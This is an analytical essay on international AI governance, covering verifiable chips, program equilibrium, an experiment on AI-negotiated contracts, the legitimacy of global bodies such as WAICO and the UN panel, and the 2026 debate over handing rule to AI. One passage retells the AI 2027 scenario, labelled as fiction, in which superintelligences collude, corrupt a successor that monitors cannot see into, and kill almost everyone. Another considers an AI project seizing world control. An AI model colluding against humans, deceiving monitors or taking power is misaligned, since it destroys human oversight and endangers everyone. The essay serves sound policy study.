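Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Everyone in the example understands the situation, and better inspection would not help because B already knows what A is building. A gains the most from a solution, since a believable promise would raise its expected share from 25 to 55. B can believe the promise only if A would lose at least 40 units by breaking it, or if something makes A unable to break it.

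### Chips with built-in rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system for AI chips called a flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything that went in or out. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys that the processor uses to sign its reports. It could also make the AI chip useless by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses.

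The processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work. If a company trained a model on 10,000 chips, their processors would combine the receipts into a single statement, for example that the training used fewer than 10²⁴ operations. A foreign government could check the signature without seeing the model or the exact number of operations. The company could also prove that no forbidden training run had taken place in a data centre by producing receipts that account for the centre's entire capacity.

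*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of treaty that could use these chips. In a verification-only agreement, the chips supply evidence and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset agreement, the chips also block whatever the treaty forbids, and no government can change the rules alone. A state that wanted to leave would have to make new chips without guarantee processors, which would give the other states time to react.

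Such chips could directly reduce B's fear of falling behind. A could let its best model run on sealed chips in B's territory, where B could use the model in private but could not copy or alter it. If A had no way to take the model back, B would be safer than if it only rented access. A would keep some advantage if it had many more chips than B.

A state could also bind itself without accepting an outside rulemaker. It would set a rule on its own chips that it could not remove for a fixed period, say two years, and its rival would do the same. If both promised to renew their commitments well before they expired, a failure to renew would give the other side some warning.

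Aarne and Petrie expect verification-only agreements to be more stable in most cases, although they are easier to break. Under such an agreement, if state A cheats and state B finds out, B can drop its own restraint at once. But if chips enforce the rules and A secretly discovers a flaw that frees its own chips, B's chips will still follow the rules. B may need much longer to free them, which would leave A as the only state without limits in the meantime.

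They illustrate the difference with a simple model. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and the first state to cheat would otherwise win with probability *p*, cheating does not pay as long as

1.5 × 0.9 × *p* < 1,

which means that *p* must be below about 74%. Quick detection keeps *p* near 50%, while a secret flaw in a ruleset could push it far higher. The limit falls to about 56% if winning is worth 2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cheating look less attractive than it may be. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the original limit would be about 68%.

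Each side would also have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with. If inspectors took apart one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

None of this was ready when Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they thought very secure versions could take several years. A cruder system could come sooner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes one that repurposes the part connecting a server to its network. Petrie and colleagues expected American export controls to create some of the demand, but a month later the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule they had in mind.

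Even a perfect guarantee processor could monitor only computation. A program that looks for weaknesses in a computer system does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them. The processor also could not stop an army from crossing a border, so it could enforce a promise about how A develops AI more easily than one about how A treats B.

### Programs that read each other

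In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for rivals to cooperate even if they meet only once and nobody can punish them afterwards. Each player hands the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. He called the result a program equilibrium.

In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, two countries would get 2.5 each if both paused, but without enforcement both advance and get 1.0 each. Suppose each country instead submits a program to choose for it, and one submits this: "If the other program is identical to this one, pause. Otherwise, advance." The other country can respond in several ways.

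| The other country's program | What happens | The other country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The identical program | Both pause | 2.5 |
| Always advance | Both advance | 1.0 |
| Always pause | Only the first country advances | 0.6 |

No response earns more than 2.5, so if both countries submit this program, neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation is still not certain, because if both submit "always advance", neither can gain by changing its program alone, and they stay in the race.

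A program that compares code word for word is fragile, because one extra space in a rival's program would end the cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. By the theorem, P can therefore be proved, so both cooperate.

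No general method can work out what every possible program will do, so FairBot will sometimes fail to find a proof and will not cooperate with a program that would have cooperated.

States are much harder to read than programs. A government can publish its constitution and its military doctrine, but it can also issue secret orders, and its successors can replace both documents. Trained AI models are also hard to read, because their behaviour depends on an enormous list of numbers and nobody can predict it by looking at them. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by having language models write their strategies as ordinary code, which other language models then read. The method worked in several simple games, including one in which players gather food together on a grid. But a language model can misread code, and a state with a lot at stake would have a strong incentive to write code that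 misleads it.

Program equilibrium also depends on an enforcer to ensure that the program each player showed is the one that runs. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that the approach has problems when a player can hide code or change it after inspection. Secure hardware could help by certifying which program is running and preventing the owner from altering it. However, researchers have defeated some of this hardware, for example by measuring how long it takes to access data in memory. Certifying which AI model is running also does not show what the model will do.

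Schlegel and Sun focus mainly on another use of secure hardware, which is to let an AI agent commit itself to forgetting. In their example, the buyer of a secret wants to check it before paying, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. An AI agent could inspect the secret inside secure hardware, report whether it was worth the price and delete what it had learned if the buyer declined. The same method might ease the old fear that inspectors are spies. An AI inspector could examine a country's most sensitive data centre, report only whether the country had broken the treaty and forget the rest.

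### Contracts negotiated by AI agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could use binding contracts to cooperate. Two copies of the same language model played a game on a board of 16 red, blue and green squares. To enter a square, a player had to give up a chip of the same colour. One player started with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also had two green chips. A player who reached the goal earned 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and otherwise got nothing.

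The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but without a contract they could break these promises, which created a small commitment problem. Wyse and colleagues ran six models on 80 boards. Only the blue player needed help on half of the boards, while on others both players did or neither did. Without contracts, an average of 32% of promised payments failed when they came due, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failed because a player had run out of chips.

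Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game began. One version turned the agreement into computer-readable terms and made the payments automatically. A player who could not make a promised payment scored zero. In another version, the players' conversation was the contract, and a separate AI judge read it at each turn to decide whether it covered a move. A third let players promise each other a share of their final points.

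Automatic payment contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% of the maximum to 89%. The differences between contracts were large on the boards where both players needed help.

| Type of contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Automatic payments | 79% |
| Conversation interpreted by a judge | 46% |

The conversational contracts did worse than no contract. They covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but both kinds usually fell just short of getting both players to the goal, so the players needed extra deals. Players with conversational contracts made fewer of these deals, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract as their reason. A vague treaty could do similar harm if governments relied on it and stopped negotiating.

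On boards where only the blue player needed help, automatic payments raised that player's average score by 68%, but the red player gained nothing significant. A leading state in the red player's position would have little reason to sign such an agreement. When players could trade points instead, the terms were often lopsided, and a red player who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

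The experiment is a limited test of treaties between states. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain much better. Each pair played a single game, so players could not build a reputation. Most importantly, the game's software enforced the contracts, and neither player could attack it, rewrite it or leave the game. The agents managed to use an enforcer they were given, but the experiment did not test whether they could create one that both sides could trust.

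### How a leading state might reassure its rivals

Limits on chips would not determine what A does with the power it already has. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was might start a war to stop the United States from gaining it.

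Reassurance is difficult partly because AI could make the United States so rich and powerful that a penalty that looks severe today would hardly matter. The country's intentions could also change, either because new leaders take office or existing leaders want more once they can have it.

Patell and Guest first consider costly signals, in which a state accepts some cost to make its promise more believable.

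| Signal | When the state pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise, for example by losing its reputation | The penalty may be smaller than the gain from domination |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | The deposit may be too small, or the state may seize it back |

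Sunk costs can show that a country is willing to fight. Mobilizing troops is expensive, so a government that does it probably cares about the dispute. Sunk costs don't work as a signal of restraint, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from calming its rivals until it is strong enough to dominate them. It would therefore spend at least as much as a peaceful state to send the same signal.

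A deposit is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. In the example of A and B, A would have to lose at least 40 units for the deposit to deter it. But if AI made the two states ten times richer, A would gain 400 units by breaking its promise, and a deposit worth 40 would no longer be enough. A could also try to capture the chips, though it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked B.

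Patell and Guest's other approach is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make domination impossible or extremely difficult instead of merely less worthwhile. The United States might build AI systems that could not design weapons capable of overwhelming a rival, or that would refuse to help use them, even on the president's orders. It might also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Their owner could fake an attack to unlock them, though, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that disables itself outside a fixed area would be harder to fool, since it would only need to detect its own location.

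Such guarantees face serious problems. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse forbidden requests reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret systems existed. An AI that helped with ordinary science might still produce discoveries with military uses. Each system would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. If engineers could make a rule survive every later generation of AI, somebody could use the same method to make a bad rule permanent.

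Some of their other proposals need no new technology. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably not be enough on its own, but that several together might reassure a rival.

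If the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use that advantage for conquest, they think reassurance would be very hard, though perhaps possible with major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful if the rival has doubts, which they consider more realistic.

The example of A and B shows why doubt about A's future power helps so much. B should attack only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to end up with 5 units. If B is certain that A will gain overwhelming power, A must persuade it that the chance of betrayal is at most 50%. If B thinks A has only a 60% chance of gaining that power, it should wait unless it thinks A would then be more than 83% likely to break its promise. Modest signals might be enough to keep B's estimate below 83%.

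### Who can override the enforcer

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues imagined a much more powerful enforcer in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in 2025. In one of its endings, American and Chinese superintelligences persuade their governments to build huge arsenals. In 2029 the governments agree to stop, and the two AIs propose replacing themselves with a successor they design together, called Consensus-1, which is supposedly meant to help America, China and everyone else flourish. Monitors watch as each country replaces its old system with it. But the AIs had already agreed to support each other against humans, and Consensus-1 serves their goals. It has no rival left, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

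The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that AIs would behave this way, but it poses a difficulty for any treaty that relies on an AI to enforce it. The monitors could confirm that every chip was running Consensus-1, but could not tell what Consensus-1 would do. Asking other AIs to check would not have helped, because the AIs capable of understanding the design had themselves corrupted it.

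An honest Consensus-1 would create a different problem, because a machine that could always force the United States and China to keep their promises could also force them to do other things. A LessWrong discussion of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes Consensus-1 as an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" whose robotic police hold rival AIs to their agreed shares of the resources in space. If nobody could override Consensus-1, it would be a singleton and anarchy between the two countries would be over, even if it only ever enforced the treaty.

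Governments could keep the power to correct or replace the machine, but whoever held that power would then decide whether the treaty was binding. Sealed chips raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If only country A can update the rules on its chips, its promise to country B is no more believable than before, but if only B can update them, B controls A's AI industry.

Aarne and Petrie's basic design gives this power to a small group of major states, all of which would have to sign any change to the rules. States outside the group would live under rules they had no part in making. Inside the group, the member least worried about AI could block every new restriction. The rules would also expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. A member that had secretly freed its own chips could therefore shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign the next version.

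Letting a majority extend the existing rules would prevent one member from doing this. But in a group of three, any two could still refuse together and make demands of the third. If a large majority of all states could change the rules, they could also use the changes against a single country, for example by slowing down the kind of chip it relied on. Great powers would probably insist on a veto to prevent this, as they did in the UN Security Council.

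The chips could instead carry a few permanent limits on future rules, such as a right to run small computations without permission. This would protect users from whoever controlled the updates. However, engineers would have to define abuse precisely enough for a chip to recognize it, and they could not later fix a mistake in the definition.

Temporary commitments are less dangerous, because a mistake lasts only until they expire. They could still last long enough to be useful, since B needs protection only until it catches up or finds another way to defend itself. But if A's lead has grown when the commitment ends, B will face the original problem from a weaker position.

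Kokotajlo's team has since published a plan that it recommends. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2040: Plan A* has the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions and spend about a decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly, so the plan does not depend on a single machine like Consensus-1. Because such a deal could be reversed, people could correct a mistake, but a government could also break its promise.

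## The rival international AI bodies of 2026 and what makes global authority legitimate

A deal such as Plan A would need somebody to run it, and most of the countries it affected would have had no part in negotiating it. They could fairly ask what gives anyone the right to tell them what to do. The question is becoming practical because China and the UN have both set up international AI bodies since 2025.

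*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard for judging bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. These institutions make rules and set consequences for breaking them, but none of them tries to monopolize force as a state does.

On their account, an institution has the right to rule if two things are true. Its officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to get others to comply. The people subject to the rules must also have a moral reason to follow them, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules, for example, has such a reason to follow even a rule that seems silly.

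An institution can be legitimate in this sense without being fully just. Governments disagree about what global justice requires, and if each supported only the institutions it considered fully just, hardly any institution would have enough support to work. But legitimacy requires more than self-interest. In Lake's theory, countries accept authority as part of a bargain, which can stop benefiting them. Buchanan and Keohane think people may keep supporting an institution through such a period if they believe it has a right to rule.

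### Why consent is not enough

The traditional view is that an international institution is legitimate if states created it by treaty. Buchanan and Keohane reject this because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no right to speak for them, so these governments cannot pass that right on to an institution.

Some people defend unanimous consent as a protection for weak states. Buchanan and Keohane reply that it gives every tyranny a veto. They add that weak states are a majority in most international institutions, and have more to fear from what strong states do outside those institutions. Unanimity is also hard to get. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a rule, the chance that all would accept it would be about 14%.

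Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to the consent of democracies. They presume that an institution is illegitimate if democracies that respect their citizens' rights do not continue to consent to it. The presumption has exceptions. For example, a democracy fighting an unjust war cannot make an institution illegitimate by objecting to its attempts to stop the war.

But even the consent of every democracy would not be enough to make a global body legitimate. A small country can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization, because staying out would cost it so much. Voters also have little control over international officials, who are several steps removed from the governments voters elected. Finally, democratic governments answer to their own citizens and can ignore foreigners. The coalition that MacAskill and Hadshar propose would face this last problem however it divided the votes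 among its eight members.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that giving everyone in the world a vote would not make global authority legitimate, because the conditions for a global democracy do not exist. A federation of today's states would include many undemocratic ones. There is also no global public, meaning a worldwide community whose members regularly discuss common problems and agree on which decisions to make together. Besides elections, a democracy worth having needs a free press, independent associations and checks on officials.

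These claims describe present conditions, so they could stop being true. Machine translation has already made it much easier for people in different countries to argue with one another, but it doesn't stop governments from jailing journalists.

### What an institution has to do instead

Buchanan and Keohane therefore combine the consent of democracies with three tests of an institution's conduct and a requirement of openness.

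The first test is minimal moral acceptability. An institution fails it by persistently violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and access to the means of subsistence. The bar is deliberately low, and an institution doesn't fail just because it missed a chance to promote human rights, since someone would first have to show that promoting them was its job.

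The second test is comparative benefit. The main reason to have global institutions is that they provide benefits states can't get without them. An institution's claim to rule is weaker if people could replace it with one that did much better, without imposing unreasonable burdens or violating basic rights.

The third test is integrity, which means that an institution follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it announces. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The most damaging accusation was that UN officials had not followed the organization's own rules on accountability.

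An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of these tests more fully. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. For that, there must be no acceptable alternative, life without the institution must be bad enough, and the institution must be able and willing to correct its faults.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution is legitimate, because its officials know much more than they do. Accountability alone does not solve this. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been very accountable, but to its biggest donors. So Buchanan and Keohane require an institution to publish its reasons, along with information outsiders can understand, and to let them challenge its goals and whom it answers to. If it persistently refuses, people may presume it is illegitimate, much as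 a buyer would distrust a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

This requirement relies on journalists, campaign groups and legislatures outside the institution. Each may know only a little, but officials cannot predict when someone will combine what they know, so they have a reason to behave. Openness also has drawbacks. Negotiators who bargain in public tend to take tougher positions, and an AI authority that published everything might reveal how to build a dangerous model. The confidential inspection methods proposed for an AI halt could reduce the second risk, though outsiders would still have to trust the inspectors.

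One objection to the standard is that Buchanan and Keohane do not say how to weigh its parts. Two fair-minded people could therefore agree on all the facts about an effective but secretive institution and still disagree about whether it is legitimate. This is a weakness because the standard is meant to help people with different moral views support the same institutions.

Another objection is that nobody elects the campaign groups that serve as outside critics, and the ones with enough staff to follow an international negotiation are often based in rich countries. They are supposed to make up for rich democracies' tendency to ignore everyone else, but they may share some of the same blind spots. Buchanan and Keohane accept that, for now, not everyone affected by an institution will be able to take part in judging it. They expect opportunities to take part to grow if people adopt their standard,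 which is possible but far from certain.

### Shanghai, the UN and the two leading powers

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. Fudan University (2026) reports that other countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later.

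By November the organization had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China says it will concentrate on practical partnerships and on helping poorer countries develop their own abilities. None of these aims implies a power to inspect data centres or punish members.

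The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarize the evidence on AI once a year, but they do not tell governments what to do. In the dialogue, governments and others meet regularly to discuss how to govern AI. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses, so they cannot address the weapons that make international anarchy most dangerous.

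The United States and China also discussed AI with each other in the autumn of 2026. Talks like these can produce promises without a way to enforce them. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither accepted inspections or a penalty for breaking the promise.

| | WAICO | UN panel and dialogue | US–China talks |
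|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 38 founding members by November 2026 | 40 experts on the panel; the dialogue is open to all UN members | Two governments |
| Powers | Cooperation and help with AI development | Reports and discussion | Whatever the two governments agree |
| Enforcement | None in its stated aims | None | Each side's own response to a broken promise |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Little power yet to violate rights | Little power to violate rights | Depends on what the two agree to do to others |
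| Comparative benefit | Possibly large for countries with little AI of their own | A shared account of the evidence | Potentially the largest, since both host leading AI developers |
| Integrity | Too new to judge | Too new to judge | Hard to check from outside |
| Consent of democracies | Some, such as Brazil, but not the United States | Broad, though the United States opposed the panel's membership | Only the United States takes part |
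| Openness to challenge | Doubtful while its host restricts the press and independent groups | Good, if the panel publishes its evidence | Poor, since diplomats usually bargain in private |

None of these bodies can yet coerce a great power. WAICO and the UN bodies cannot force even a small country to change its AI policy, and the United States and China cannot safely force each other to keep a promise.

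WAICO's membership shows why Buchanan and Keohane do not judge legitimacy only by how many states sign up. Brazil's elected government has a much stronger claim to speak for its people than the government of Belarus does. A poor country with any kind of government may still have good reason to join if WAICO gives it training and computing power it could not get elsewhere. An early test of integrity would be whether WAICO's staff could publish a finding that embarrassed China.

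The UN panel has a better claim to broad consent, but the American government has resisted it. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A few months earlier, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. American opposition to a panel that only writes reports suggests that Washington would also resist a body that tried to exercise such control.

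The bodies with the best claim to legitimacy have the least power. An institution can easily be legitimate when it requires nothing that a government would mind giving. If American and Chinese officials agreed to shut down unlicensed data centres in every other country, they might prevent a disaster, but they would be ruling over six billion people who had no say.

The bodies could partly make up for one another's faults. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution's legitimacy depends on the organizations around it as well as on its own conduct. The UN panel could check the technical claims behind a Chinese-American agreement, and the UN's other members could ask for a vote on any rule that bound them. WAICO could give poorer countries enough expertise to argue back. But rivalry could do harm if governments joined whichever body required the least of them.

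### What the public says

An institution without public support would find it hard to govern, even if it had a right to rule. To measure potential support for a world government, the political scientists Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed more than 40,000 people in 17 countries. They randomly varied the kind of world government people judged, including whether it was democratic and whether it dealt only with global problems.

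In nearly all the countries, most people favoured a democratic world government confined to global issues such as climate change. The United States was the main exception.

Because Ghassim and Pauli assigned the descriptions at random, they could show that the institution's design changed people's answers. This is good evidence against the common assumption that voters would reject any world government, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a real one. Survey respondents can take the word "democratic" at face value, and they do not have to pay taxes to the new government or obey a law that their country voted against. Real campaigns would also present voters with arguments on both sides.

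The American public is the least willing to join a world government, and the United States is also one of the hardest countries to coerce, so a world government that most of humanity supported might still have to do without it. The result also doesn't support an undemocratic world government.

### Power taken without consent

Suppose an AI project takes control of the world without asking anyone, then prevents a war, cures most diseases and makes everyone rich. Many people would be glad it acted, but it is less clear that they would owe it obedience.

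A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient to save her life. The emergency justifies the operation, but it does not entitle the doctor to run her affairs once she wakes up. Similarly, a government might be justified in destroying a foreign laboratory that was about to release a deadly virus, but the government would not gain the right to tax the country where the laboratory was.

Buchanan and Keohane's account supports this distinction. By the right to rule, they mean both that an institution is justified in acting and that people have a reason to comply with its rules even when they disagree with them. They think an institution's benefits can give people a reason not to obstruct it, but that it has a right to rule only if it also meets the rest of the standard.

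A conqueror would quote their exception for extraordinary circumstances. The project could say that there was no alternative, that the danger was extreme and that it meant to correct its faults later. But a project that has disabled every rival has itself removed the alternatives. It would also always pass the test of comparative benefit, because nothing would be left to compare it with.

A fairer test compares the takeover with every option that was available beforehand. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if nobody acts, 8% under a treaty that governments could have signed, and 5% if the project takes over. The project's leaders might claim credit for cutting the risk by 15 percentage points. But the takeover improves on the treaty by only 3 points, and they have to weigh that gain against ruling eight billion people without their agreement. Their case is much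 stronger if a treaty really was impossible, though they also have the most to gain from believing that it was.

Power that begins in conquest can become legitimate later. William of Normandy conquered England in 1066, but few people now think this makes English law void. Over the centuries, people in England gained courts, a parliament and eventually the power to vote their rulers out. A world ruler could begin a similar transition sooner by setting a date for elections and giving other people control of enough weapons and computers to make sure the elections took place.

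Popularity alone would be poor evidence that this had happened. People who grew up under the project might sincerely approve of it, but if it chose what they learned and which critics they heard, it would have produced the approval it used to justify itself. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of openness is most useful here, but also most fragile, because it depends on independent critics outside the institution and a world ruler could make sure there were none.

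### Whether an AI could have a right to rule

A ruler wiser and fairer than any human government would be the hardest case for anyone who insists that authority requires consent. In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI began to argue openly about whether people should create one. The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in October in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: ‘Handoverism’* that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense. Handoverists put human interests first but think AI systems with the right goals might serve those interests best if they were in charge.

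Alexander describes five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander prefers this version.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These systems should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, which he thinks would be much better than locking in people's current values. This answers one worry about permanent rule, that it would preserve its founders' mistakes. However, a ruler that reconsiders its values would still be the only one deciding whether to change them.

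The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority might support handover. He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A patient has reason to follow a good pharmacist's instructions about which drugs not to combine. If an AI were better than any government at preventing wars and pandemics, people might have the same kind of reason to follow it. But Raz made an exception for matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Choosing whom to marry is one example, and choosing the direction of one's society may be another.

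David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, argues that someone can be right about what to do and still have no right to give orders, because other people may reasonably refuse to accept that person as their superior. An AI's test scores would show that it was a good adviser, but they would not remove this objection.

Teslo does not see where most of humanity would get to consent to such a regime. At the moment, they probably wouldn't. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of people in the AI safety community outside the leading companies support some version of it, as does a larger share of those in core roles at those companies. Her figures are a personal impression after a few weeks in San Francisco, but if they are even roughly right, support for handover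 is much more common among the people closest to the decision than among the public.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, puts it more bluntly: "I do not consent." Zhou thinks perfect alignment is impossible because every person, group and AI is a coalition of conflicting wills. No ruler could satisfy all of them, so a permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist it. Ordinary governments create losers too, but people who lose an election can win the next one or move abroad.

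Some forms of handover would leave people more control than others. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing AI systems decisions from handing them trust. A child king who relies on his Grand Vizier is still the king, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war needs to understand the vizier. An AI could also make all the important decisions while people and other AI systems monitored it closely enough that nobody had to trust it. Humans might be legally in charge in both cases, but they would actually be in charge only if they could still understand what the AI was doing and overrule it.

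So an AI could probably hold some kinds of authority legitimately. Hardly anyone minds obeying a traffic light, because drivers mainly need to follow the same signal and care little which one. An AI that assigned satellites to orbits would do similar work. An AI that judged whether a country had broken a treaty would need more safeguards, such as a fixed term, published reasons and a human court that could reverse its rulings. Alexander's last version would have no such court. Buchanan and Keohane count both equal treatment of everyone's interests and public deliberation as democratic values. The AI in that version might treat everyone's interests equally, but people would no longer make public decisions by reasoning with one another.

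Many people in the industry reject handover. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in November that he does not want people to surrender their free will to AI and that legitimate democratic processes must govern it. Lovely (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for companies to build AGI. The public doesn't vote on most inventions, and democracies usually regulate a technology after it appears, but this works badly for a technology that might be able to overrule the regulators.

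*Being Against Handoverism* (2026) argues that people inside the AI companies who oppose handover have no workable alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using aligned AI systems to monitor others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But he thinks this would fail at the present rate of progress, and he does not know how to set or enforce a limit on that rate. The essay concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids both a handover and anything at least as bad.

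If that is right, whoever decides to build superintelligence mostly makes the choice between handover and human control, so people would have to consent before that decision. In a referendum held afterwards, they would be voting on a ruler they might be unable to remove, and which could probably predict or determine how they would vote.
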